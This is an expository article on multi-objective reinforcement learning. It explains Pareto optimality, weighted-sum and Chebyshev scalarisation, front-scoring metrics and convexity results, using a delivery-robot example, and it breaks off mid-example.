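# Pareto, constrained and lexicographic objectives in reinforcement learning, and their assumptions of gradients and convexity

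## Reinforcement learning with more than one objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical score for it, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of that score over time. The textbook theory assumes a single score, but most practical problems have several. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want to generate energy, supply water for irrigation and avoid floods. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps such scores separate, is the study of what "best" can mean when they conflict and how to compute the behaviour that is best in each sense.

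### The Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent and its environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because one can always include the whole history in the state (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

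One run from a starting state to an end is an episode, and its record of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours earning rewards early. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. For a task of known, fixed length, one can set $\gamma = 1$, which removes discounting.

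A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$, and the agent draws from that distribution. The expected return $J(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ averaged over the randomness in the environment and in the policy's draws. An optimal policy has the highest $J(\pi)$.

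With a single reward, any two policies can be compared by their expected return, and some deterministic policy always achieves the maximum. Neither is guaranteed when there are several objectives.

### Rewards as vectors, and a robot with three routes

A multi-objective MDP differs from the ordinary kind in one place. The reward function returns a vector, with one entry for each objective, so the return is a vector too. Its expectation is the value vector of the policy:

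$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\right]$$

Each entry is just the expected return that the policy would have if that objective were the only one.

Take a delivery robot with one parcel and three ways across town. Its owner cares about speed and safety, and higher is better on both (the numbers are invented):

| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
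| Road | 10 | 0 |
| Alley | 4 | 4 |
| Park | 0 | 10 |

This example is a small MDP with one decision state and three actions, each of which ends the episode. The agent receives the whole reward at once, so there is nothing to discount, and the value vectors of the three deterministic policies are the rows of the table.

The road is faster than the park but less safe, and the two value vectors don't determine which objective matters more. The same goes for road and alley, and for alley and park. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) makes the usual general point that value vectors define only a partial order over policies. Two policies are comparable when one is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, but many pairs don't meet this condition.

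The robot could also choose its route at random. If it takes the road, alley and park with probabilities $p_R$, $p_A$ and $p_P$, its value vector is $(10p_R + 4p_A,\; 4p_A + 10p_P)$. Choosing between the road and the park with equal probability gives $(5, 5)$, which beats the alley on both objectives. No single route gives at least 5 on both. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes more generally that stochastic policies can reach outcomes that no deterministic policy attains. The solution to the robot problem therefore depends on whether the robot is allowed to randomise.

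Whether to allow randomized policies is a practical question. Hayes and colleagues note that patients would probably object to a random choice between medicines, and that nobody wants a dam policy that might flood the town, however good its other outcomes.

There is also a catch in what $(5, 5)$ means. No delivery ever scores 5 and 5. Half of them score 10 on speed and 0 on safety, and the other half score the reverse. Suppose the owner judges a result by its worse entry. Apply that rule to the averages and the coin gets 5, against 4 for the alley. Apply it to each delivery and then average, and the coin gets 0 while the alley still gets 4. Hayes and colleagues call the first criterion scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns, and illustrate them with a commuter. Someone whose employer is relaxed about starting times can be late on some days and early on others,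 so the average is what counts. Someone who pays a fine for each late arrival needs every single journey to go well. Value vectors are averages, and they serve the first commuter. (If the rule is a plain weighted sum, the two criteria agree and the problem goes away.)

### Three ways to choose

Practitioners mostly impose the missing order by scalarising, which means turning the vector into a single number, usually by a weighted sum. They can then run an ordinary single-objective algorithm to get a policy. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineer picks the weights before anyone has seen the options, then adjusts them until the behaviour looks acceptable. Outcomes also need not change in proportion to the weights. With a weight of 0.49 on speed and 0.51 on safety, the robot's best route is the park. Swapping the two weights makes the road the best route, and safety falls from 10 to 0.

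A single score also makes a decision hard to question afterwards. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. If its owner asks why it did not swerve, a robot with one score can report only that swerving would have lowered that score by 3.451. A robot with separate scores could report that swerving would have almost eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then say whether the estimate or the priorities were wrong.

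There are three main alternatives to a fixed set of weights. The first is to keep every undominated policy, meaning one for which no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one, and let a person choose among them. Without randomisation, this keeps all three routes. The second is to set a limit, such as safety of at least 4, and maximise speed among the policies that meet it. Without randomisation, this selects the alley. The third is to rank the objectives, so that safety comes first and speed counts only between policies that tie on safety. This selects the park.

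### The policy gradient

With three routes one can read the answers off a table. In a realistic problem the policy is a neural network with a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and nobody can enumerate the possibilities. The usual approach is to start somewhere and improve. *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls policy-gradient optimisation the workhorse behind many of the field's recent successes, in robotics and increasingly in large language models. It rests on one formula:

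$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\left(\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right) R(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory sampled by running the current policy, and $R(\tau)$ is its return. The left-hand side is the direction in which a small parameter change raises the expected return fastest.

On the right, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes the action just taken more probable in that state. The return multiplies it. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, a positive return moves the parameters towards repeating the action, a negative return moves them away from it, and a return of larger magnitude moves them further. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is an average over episodes, which a learner estimates from a sample of episodes it runs.

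The derivation starts from the expected return, which is a sum over trajectories of probability times return. Only the probability depends on $\theta$. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ turns the gradient of that sum back into an average over trajectories, which the learner can estimate by sampling. A trajectory's probability is the product of the starting state's probability, the transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. The learner therefore needs no model of the environment. It also does not differentiate the reward, which enters the formula only as a number.

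*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced the REINFORCE family of algorithms, which are built on this idea. Williams proved that, with one common learning rate, the average update is proportional to the gradient of expected reward. The proof requires only what Williams calls "certain obvious differentiability conditions" on the distribution from which the learner draws its outputs.

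The robot makes this concrete. Give it one parameter per route and let a softmax (exponentiate each parameter, then divide by the total) turn them into probabilities. Start with all three parameters equal, so each route has probability 1/3. When the robot takes the road, the gradient of the log probability is $(2/3, -1/3, -1/3)$, in the order road, alley, park, and the speed return multiplies it by 10. An alley trip contributes $(-1/3, 2/3, -1/3)$ times 4. A park trip contributes nothing, since its speed is 0. The average of the three is roughly

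$$(1.78,\; -0.22,\; -1.56),$$

so training on speed shifts probability towards the road and away from the park, as one would hope.

The alley's entry is slightly negative, even though every alley trip pushes the alley's probability up, because road trips push the road's probability up more. This is one reason single-episode estimates are noisy, and why practical versions subtract a baseline from the return, typically an estimate of the average return. The average speed here is about 4.67, so with that baseline an alley trip scores $-0.67$ and correctly pushes the alley's probability down. Murphy shows that a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average gradient unchanged.

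The same calculation for safety gives the mirror image, $(-1.56, -0.22, 1.78)$. Each objective has a well-defined gradient, but the two gradients have opposite signs for the road and the park, and the formula doesn't determine which to follow. Adding them with equal weights gives $(0.22, -0.44, 0.22)$, a step that moves probability from the alley to the other two routes.

### "Gradients" and "convexity"

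Multi-objective methods are often described as needing gradients and assuming convexity. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives a common version of the first claim, in which gradient-based methods are used where the objectives are differentiable and evolutionary algorithms where gradient information is unavailable. This description is fine as an introduction but almost no help in judging whether a method suits a given problem, because "gradients" and "convexity" each refer to several different assumptions.

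The theory in *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) assumes that every objective is twice continuously differentiable as a function of the policy's parameters. Williams's differentiability condition applies to the learner's output distribution, so the reward can be any number the environment returns. The robot's reward is a three-row table that can't be differentiated, but its expected speed, $10\,\pi_\theta(\text{road}) + 4\,\pi_\theta(\text{alley})$, is a smooth function of $\theta$. Murphy describes a family of methods for deterministic policies that differentiate a learned estimate of value with respect to the action. These methods require continuous actions, such as a steering angle, and so can't be used for a choice between road, alley and park.

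Convexity is a more difficult assumption than gradients, partly because papers apply it to different sets and functions. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking* assumes that the set of parameters is convex, which describes the search space but does not establish whether the set of achievable trade-offs is convex. *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* describes the expected return as a non-convex function of the policy, even under the direct parameterisation, where the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. The robot's expected return is linear in these probabilities because it decides only once. Over several steps the probabilities multiply, so the expected return is no longer linear in them.

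The achievable set is the set of all value vectors that the permitted policies can produce. Papers can appear to disagree about whether weighted sums can reach all of the best trade-offs in this set. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on an earlier result that they can, because the set is convex. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports an experiment in which they did not. On a benchmark whose trade-off curve bends inwards, Q-learning (a method that estimates the value of each action and then takes the best) could not approximate the curve with 11 different weight settings. A method that keeps track of undominated vectors found most of the solutions.

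The likely explanation is that the two works consider different kinds of policies. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, states that the favourable result holds when the policy space includes all stochastic policies, but cautions that this assumption may be too strong in practice. Q-learning usually produces a deterministic policy. The robot example shows the same difference. Its three routes alone give three isolated points, while randomising among them makes every point in the filled triangle between them achievable.

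None of these properties guarantees the others. For example, a long task that allows every stochastic policy can have a convex achievable set even though its expected return is non-convex in the policy. Deciding whether a method applies therefore requires checking each assumption separately.

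## Pareto-optimal policies and the methods that find them

Anyone who wants to keep every worthwhile policy and choose among them later needs an exact test for which ones to throw away. The test is dominance, the comparison that decides which policies count as undominated. In symbols, with $\succ_P$ read as "dominates":

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi} \iff V_i^{\pi'} \ge V_i^{\pi} \text{ for all } i, \text{ and } V_j^{\pi'} > V_j^{\pi} \text{ for some } j$$

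A policy is Pareto-optimal if no permitted policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of value vectors of the Pareto-optimal policies.

Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal depends on which other policies are permitted. Road (10, 0), alley (4, 4) and park (0, 10) are all Pareto-optimal if the robot must commit to one route, but the alley is not if the robot may choose by coin toss. Memory also changes which returns are achievable. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can collect a package for a reward of (3, 0) or deliver one for (0, 3), and that always returns to the same state. A deterministic policy without memory must repeat the same action forever, which earns (30, 0) or (0, 30) with a discount factor of 0.9. A policy that remembers its last action can alternate, which earns about (15.8, 14.2) without any randomness. From here on,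 the robot commits to a single route unless a coin toss is explicitly allowed.

Some guarantees cover only weak Pareto optimality, a weaker property that a policy has if no other policy beats it on every objective at once. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five actions, two of which earn (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). No action earns more than 0.8 on the first objective, so both are weakly Pareto-optimal, although nobody who cares at all about the second objective would pick (0.8, 0.2).

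### Which policies are worth keeping

A Pareto front can contain infinitely many value vectors. Hayes and colleagues define smaller sets according to which users' preferences the sets must cover. A user's utility function turns a value vector into one number, and it is increasing if raising an entry of the vector never lowers that number. The simplest increasing utility function is a weighted sum with positive weights.

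In this literature, the convex hull is the set of policies that are best for at least one weighted sum with positive weights. In geometry, the term means the whole filled shape around a set of points. A convex coverage set is a subset of the hull that still contains a best policy for every choice of weights. The two differ only in how they treat ties. Suppose the city opens a canal path worth (5, 5). With equal weights, the road, park and canal all score 5, so the canal belongs to the hull. A coverage set can leave it out because the road or the park scores at least as well for every choice of weights.

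| Set | Three original routes | With the canal added |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto front | road, alley, park | road, canal, park |
| Convex hull | road, park | road, canal, park |
| Smallest convex coverage set | road, park | road, park |

A full Pareto front contains an optimal policy for every increasing utility function of the value vector. With finitely many policies, this holds because any policy that maximises the user's utility is either Pareto-optimal or dominated by a Pareto-optimal policy, whose utility can't be lower.

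A convex coverage set guarantees this only for weighted sums. An owner who judges a route by its worse entry values both the road and the park at 0, so a coverage set of those two omits every route that owner values. Even the full front guarantees this only for utilities of average returns, which excludes an owner who needs every delivery to go well.

Hayes and colleagues argue against computing the Pareto front by default, because it is often too large and much of it may be useless to the person who has to choose. They would start with what is known about the user's utility. For example, if the objectives are quantities of goods for sale on an open market, the utility is the sum of prices times quantities, so a convex coverage set is enough even if the prices fluctuate.

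### Sweeping the weights

The oldest method for finding such a set is to repeat linear scalarisation, training and storing a policy for one choice of weights, then doing the same with new weights. This works with ordinary algorithms because weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up gives the same result as weighting the totals.

Suppose the robot puts weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on safety. The road scores $10w$, the park scores $10(1-w)$, and the alley scores 4 for any $w$. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so the better of the road and the park always scores at least 5. No weights make the alley best, so trying more weights won't find it.

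The robot example illustrates a general result. Qiu and colleagues prove that maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives always gives a Pareto-optimal policy if every weight is strictly positive, but that a deterministic Pareto-optimal policy may not maximize the sum for any choice of weights. If a weight is zero, the resulting policy is only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto-optimal. In their five-action example, putting all the weight on the first objective leaves (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7) tied, although (0.8, 0.7) is better on the second objective.

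Weights also give poor control over the trade-off. The robot still jumps from park to road at equal weights even if it can randomize, taking the road with any probability $p$ and the park otherwise. The value vectors $(10p, 10(1-p))$ form a straight line. At equal weights every point on the line scores 5, and at any other weights one of the ends scores highest, so no choice of weights singles out a particular mixture.

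### Chebyshev scalarisation

Chebyshev scalarisation measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point $\mathbf{z}$, whose entries are the best values attainable on each objective separately. It then minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_i \; \lambda_i \left(z_i - V_i^{\pi}\right)$$

The robot's ideal point is (10, 10), which no route attains. With equal weights, which one can set to 1 here, the calculation is:

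| Route | Speed shortfall | Safety shortfall | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Alley | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Park | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The alley wins. If the weights sum to 1, it wins whenever the weight on speed is between 0.375 and 0.625. The road wins above that range, and the park wins below it. Qiu and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal policy can be reached this way with some choice of positive weights, whether or not the policies may randomise.

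A maximum depends only on the worst entry, so it can't distinguish (1, 2) from (1, 1) when the first entry is the worse one, and the minimiser may be only weakly Pareto-optimal. Röpke and colleagues break such ties in a standard way, by adding a small multiple of the sum of the objectives.

A more serious problem is that the Chebyshev score is not additive. Taking the maximum at each step and then summing generally gives a different result from summing each objective over the steps and then taking the maximum, so one can't compute a Chebyshev reward at each step and use it in an ordinary algorithm. The maximum is also not differentiable at some points. Qiu and colleagues avoid both problems by reformulating the objective with a second set of weights. Their algorithm shifts these weights towards whichever objective currently has the largest shortfall, while the policy improves on the resulting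 weighted sum. The number of episodes it needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. The algorithm applies only to stochastic policies, and they leave an efficient one for deterministic policies as an open question. This limitation matters because deterministic policies are the case in which Chebyshev scalarisation reaches policies that weighted sums miss.

### Scoring a front

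To compare two methods one has to compare two sets of value vectors, and the most common score is the hypervolume. It is the area (or volume, with more objectives) of the region that a set $F$ dominates, measured down to a fixed reference point $\mathbf{z}_{\text{ref}}$:

$$HV(F) = \text{vol}\left(\bigcup_{\mathbf{v} \in F} [\mathbf{z}_{\text{ref}}, \mathbf{v}]\right)$$

A higher hypervolume can mean better policies or a wider spread of them, but it can also result from the choice of reference point. Suppose one method finds road and park while another finds road and alley. With a reference point of (−10, −10), the first method scores 300 and the second 256. With a reference point of (−1, −1), the same policies score 21 and 31, which reverses the ranking.

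*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) presents MORL/D, a framework that assembles algorithms from interchangeable parts, and tests it on a version of Deep Sea Treasure. In this benchmark, a submarine fetches one treasure, and the more valuable treasures lie further away. The Pareto front bends inwards, so most of its points do not maximise any weighted sum of the objectives. MORL/D used Chebyshev scalarisation. The comparison method, a form of Q-learning, used weighted sums and found only the two extreme points.

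The two extreme points had a higher hypervolume than the set MORL/D found, but MORL/D did better on average distance from the true front. MORL/D found points where the front curves inward, but it sometimes missed points near one end, mainly because it explored too little. Adding a point to a set can never shrink the region it dominates, so MORL/D's hypervolume was lower because of the missing points near the end, and the inward points added too little to make up for them.

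Another common score, expected utility, is the average utility that many users would get if each chose their best policy in the set. Researchers usually compute it with weighted sums, under which the inward points add nothing to the score, so Felten and colleagues left it out of this comparison. They recommend using several scores and plotting the front where possible. This seems right, because it is hard to tell from the hypervolume alone whether a method has found the inward points.

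### Dividing the front into constrained problems

One can also search for the front region by region. Röpke and colleagues do this with Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), an algorithm that tracks where undiscovered Pareto-optimal policies could still be.

For the robot, IPRO begins by maximising each objective alone. This finds the road and the park, and gives the ideal corner (10, 10). Minimising each objective alone gives a bottom corner, (0, 0). The front lies in the box between these two corners. IPRO then takes a lower corner of the unexplored region and runs a solver, called a Pareto oracle, to look for a policy that beats this corner on every objective.

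Starting from (0, 0), the solver returns the alley, at (4, 4). Any point below (4, 4) on both objectives is now dominated, and no route can be above it on both, because otherwise the solver would not have returned the alley. Two rectangles remain, with lower corners at (4, 0) and (0, 4). The solver fails at (4, 0) because no single route has speed above 4 and safety above 0, so IPRO discards that rectangle. The solver also fails at (0, 4), and the search ends after three calls.

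The record also limits how much the search can have missed. IPRO measures the distance from each upper corner of the unexplored region to the nearest solution already found, where distance is the largest difference on any one objective. No undiscovered solution can be further from the nearest known one than the largest of these distances. For the robot, this bound is 10 at the start, 4 once the solver has found the alley, and 0 at the end. A user who can accept an error of 4 could stop after one call to the solver.

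If $k_j$ is the range of objective $j$ divided by the tolerated error, rounded up, the number of calls is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{d} k_j - \prod_{j=1}^{d} (k_j - 1)$$

for $d$ objectives. With every range at 10 and a tolerance of 1, this comes to 19 calls for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four. Each call means training a policy, so the method suits problems with few objectives.

The solver can tackle either a Chebyshev problem with the lower corner as its reference point, or a constrained problem that maximises the sum of the objectives while keeping each above its value at the corner. In both cases, the guarantees assume that the solver finds a suitable policy whenever one exists. For deterministic policies with memory, that problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In their experiments, Röpke and colleagues therefore used three standard deep learning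 algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO), adapted to the Chebyshev score. They also added a procedure that corrects earlier mistakes when later results reveal them.

On Deep Sea Treasure, which has a non-convex front, IPRO had an error of 0 with DQN or PPO, while GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning, which rely on weighted sums, had average errors of 5.2 and 28.6. On Minecart, a mining task designed to have a convex front, the same two methods did best, with an error of 0.42 against 0.54 for the best version of IPRO. Assuming convexity therefore helped slightly on Minecart but greatly increased error on Deep Sea Treasure. IPRO's error also depended on the solver. On a task with four objectives, it was 2.84 with A2C and 15.02 with DQN. IPRO also tended to need more experience than the other methods because it learns one policy at a time.

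Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use constraints more loosely, and so can handle more objectives. Their method, C-MORL, first trains a handful of policies with fixed weights. It then picks the ones with the most empty space around them on the front, using a measure of crowding familiar from the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II. From each chosen policy $\pi_r$ it pushes one objective $l$ upwards while holding the others near their current values:

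$$\max_{\pi} V_l^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^{\pi} \ge \beta V_i^{\pi_r} \text{ for all } i \ne l$$

Here $\beta$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The algorithm repeats this for each objective, keeps the undominated results and looks for gaps again.

Starting from the park route with $\beta = 0.4$, the robot must keep safety at 4 or more, and the alley is the fastest route that does so. With $\beta = 0.9$, the value that worked best on a simulated walking robot, only the park qualifies. A neural network can usually give up a little safety for a little speed, but this robot can't make such small trades because it has only three separate routes to choose from.

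After training, C-MORL takes a user's weights and returns the stored policy with the highest weighted sum. Even if its constrained steps had found the alley, this rule would never return it.

C-MORL's running time grows in proportion to the number of objectives. On a building-heating task with nine objectives, its hypervolume was about 9% higher than that of the next best method, and three other methods failed to finish within 100 hours. Splitting a fixed training budget among too many initial policies reduces the hypervolume. On a hopping robot, six initial policies gave a slightly higher hypervolume than three, but eleven gave the lowest.

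### One policy that takes the preference as input

Storing a separate network for each trade-off is wasteful when similar trade-offs require similar behaviour. A preference-conditioned policy is a single network that takes the user's weights and the state as input. The algorithm samples many different weights during training, and the user can later change the behaviour by changing the weights. This method assumes that similar weights require similar behaviour, which can fail badly under weighted sums, as the robot's jump from park to road showed.

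Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, replace the weighted sum with a smoothed Chebyshev score:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \sigma \log \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{\lambda_i (z_i - V_i^{\pi})}{\sigma}\right)$$

As the smoothing parameter $\sigma$ shrinks, this approaches the ordinary largest shortfall. For problems with finitely many states and actions, and policies that may randomise, they prove that each set of positive weights has exactly one optimal value vector, which is Pareto-optimal, and that every Pareto-optimal vector is optimal for some weights. As long as no weight is too close to zero, a small change in the weights moves the optimum by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

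The robot with a coin shows why this helps. Under the ordinary Chebyshev score, a weight of 0.7 on speed makes it take the road 70% of the time. Its value vector is then (7, 3), and the weighted shortfalls are equal at 2.1. As the weight changes, the value vector moves smoothly along the line between park and road, whereas under a weighted sum it would jump from one to the other.

The algorithm of Kubo and colleagues reaches the optimum by solving a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. In each round, it calculates how much a slight increase in each objective would improve the score, and uses these rates as weights. It then improves the policy for the weighted sum of the objectives, with a penalty for straying from the previous policy. The gap to the best score shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. The proofs of these results assume exact computation over a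 table of states, so they motivate the neural-network version but don't cover it.

On eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions, the neural-network version had an average hypervolume rank of 1.75 among six methods, compared with 4.12 for C-MORL and 4.25 for linear weights. Its lead on expected utility was slim, with an average rank of 3.12 against 3.38 for the next-best method and an uncertainty of about half a rank on each. The full update was hard to keep stable in tasks with continuous actions, so Kubo and colleagues tested a simpler variant on those. This variant tied for the best hypervolume rank among methods that don't learn a model of the environment.

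### Fronts and portfolios for language models

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model to be helpful, harmless and perhaps funny. A separate reward model scores replies on each quality, and users want different mixtures of these qualities. Training one model for each mixture takes a lot of compute.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) write the preference into the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train one model on the corresponding weighted sum of rewards. They found that drawing mostly balanced weights during training worked for harmlessness against helpfulness. For humour against helpfulness, the Pareto front collapsed under mostly balanced weights, and drawing mostly lopsided weights restored it.

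MAESTRO adjusts the distribution of preferences as it trains. In each round, it draws preference weights, generates replies and scores them. It then shifts the distribution towards the weights with the lowest scores and trains the model on weights drawn from the new distribution. One possible weakness is that the update uses the score itself rather than its distance from the best achievable score, so it doesn't distinguish preferences that training has neglected from those that are just hard to satisfy.

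Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on two dialogue datasets and a summarisation task, with up to three objectives. It produced the best Pareto front on most tasks. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half the time any alternative needed and a tenth of the time needed to train a separate model for each preference.

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) presents PALM, an algorithm that builds a portfolio of several models while trying to keep their number small. For every weighting of the rewards, the portfolio contains a model close to the best achievable for that weighting. The paper describes the portfolio as a relaxed convex coverage set, and it has the same limitation of offering no guarantee to a user who judges a model by its weakest quality.

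A model trained for one set of weights is nearly optimal for similar weights, so PALM needs only a finite grid of weights. An evenly spaced grid works badly when one weight is small. With steps of 0.1, the nearest grid point to (0.95, 0.05) can be (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the smaller weight. PALM instead makes the spacing proportional to the weights and stops refining the grid close to zero. It then trains new models only for weights where its existing models might not be good enough, and finally removes redundant models.

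For $d$ rewards the portfolio has at most

$$d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}$$

models, where $\mu$ and $\alpha$ set the proportional and absolute error. This worst case is far from compact. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ it allows about 557 models for two rewards and over 230,000 for three. In practice the savings come from the selective training and the pruning. In their experiments, PALM's portfolios generally came closer to the best achievable scores than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights.

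## When the achievable trade-offs form a convex set

PALM, like any method that sweeps the weights, trains only policies that are best for some weighted sum of the objectives. If the set of achievable value vectors is convex, every Pareto-optimal vector maximises some weighted sum, so these methods can in principle reach the whole front. With finitely many states and actions, the set is convex whenever the agent may use any stochastic policy.

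### From visit frequencies to weights

The proof works with occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is a table of how often it visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to 1. The robot with three routes decides only once, so its table amounts to the three route probabilities.

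Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, because an agent can't leave a state more often than it enters it. For every state $s'$, the visits must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a)$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution over starting states. Any non-negative table that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, meaning one that looks only at the current state. To recover the policy, divide each entry by the total for its state:

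$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_b \mu(s,b)}$$

If the agent never visits a state, any action will do there. The equations are linear, so a weighted average of two tables that satisfy them also satisfies them. The occupancy measures therefore form a convex set, specifically a polytope, which has flat sides and finitely many corners.

Averaging two policies' occupancy measures is different from averaging their action probabilities. Suppose the robot makes two turns in another town. Two lefts lead to a fast road worth (10, 0), two rights lead through a park worth (0, 10), and one of each leads to a dead end worth (0, 0). Averaging the action probabilities of "always left" and "always right" gives a robot that tosses a coin at every junction. Half its trips end at the dead end, and its value vector is (2.5, 2.5). Without discounting, the occupancy measure counts expected visits, so in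 the average of the two occupancy measures, half the trips go left at the first junction. Only "always left" reaches the next junction on that side, so every trip that arrives there turns left again. Likewise, every trip that goes right turns right again. The recovered policy tosses a coin at the first junction and then repeats the same turn, which is worth (5, 5), halfway between the original policies' value vectors.

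The value vector is linear in the occupancy measure:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{V}^\pi = \sum_{s}\sum_{a}\mathbf{r}(s,a)\,\mu_\pi(s,a)$$

A linear map turns straight lines into straight lines (or single points), so the achievable set is a convex polytope as well.

To find the weights, take a Pareto-optimal value vector $\mathbf{v}$ and consider the set of vectors that beat it on every objective. None of them is achievable. This set and the achievable set are both convex and don't overlap, so by the separating hyperplane theorem a flat surface separates them. The direction perpendicular to that surface gives the weights. No weight can be negative, because the set of better vectors extends without limit in every objective. Since $\mathbf{v}$ lies on the surface, it maximises the weighted sum among achievable vectors.

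If the robot can flip a coin to choose among its three routes, the Pareto front is the line segment between road and park. Every point on that segment maximizes the equally weighted sum of the objectives, including (5, 5), which dominates the alley. Convexity also explains why replacing the limits in a constrained problem with weighted penalties can leave the optimal value unchanged (a zero duality gap).

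*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves the corresponding result for long-run average cost per step, under a standard condition on how the states connect. It also proves that letting policies use memory does not enlarge the achievable set. The robot that alternates between collecting and delivering packages illustrates the point about memory in the discounted case. Its value vector of about (15.8, 14.2) lies on the line between (30, 0) and (0, 30), so a robot without memory can match it by collecting with probability of about 0.53 at every step.

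### The dispute over weighted sums

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, argued that scalarisation has "fundamental limitations" for finding Pareto-optimal policies. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, say that paper gave rise to a belief, held for over a decade, that the achievable set has an irregular shape even for stationary stochastic policies, and that weighted sums therefore can't find the whole front. They prove that the set is convex for these policies and that every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some non-negative weights.

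The disagreement was narrower than this account suggests. Lu and colleagues note that their convexity result also follows from a theorem about occupancy measures that Kallenberg proved in 1983. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), which Vamplew co-wrote, had already stated that a convex coverage set of deterministic policies is enough if the agent may randomise. The agent can draw one of these policies at the start of each episode and follow it throughout. The survey concluded that a full Pareto coverage set is necessary only when policies must be deterministic and the utility is non-linear.

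*An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) also restricts the 2008 limitation to deterministic policies, and cites Lu and colleagues for the stochastic case. The 2008 result is compatible with that of Lu and colleagues, who add a direct proof for stationary policies and explain why weighted sums still do badly in practice.

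Their running example has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions, $a_0$ and $a_1$. In $s_0$ the actions earn (1, 5) and (5, 1), and in $s_1$ they earn (10, 1) and (5, 2). Whatever the agent does, it stays where it is with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5. For an agent that starts in $s_0$, the value vector works out as 1.5 times its expected reward in $s_0$ plus 0.5 times its expected reward in $s_1$. The four deterministic policies give:

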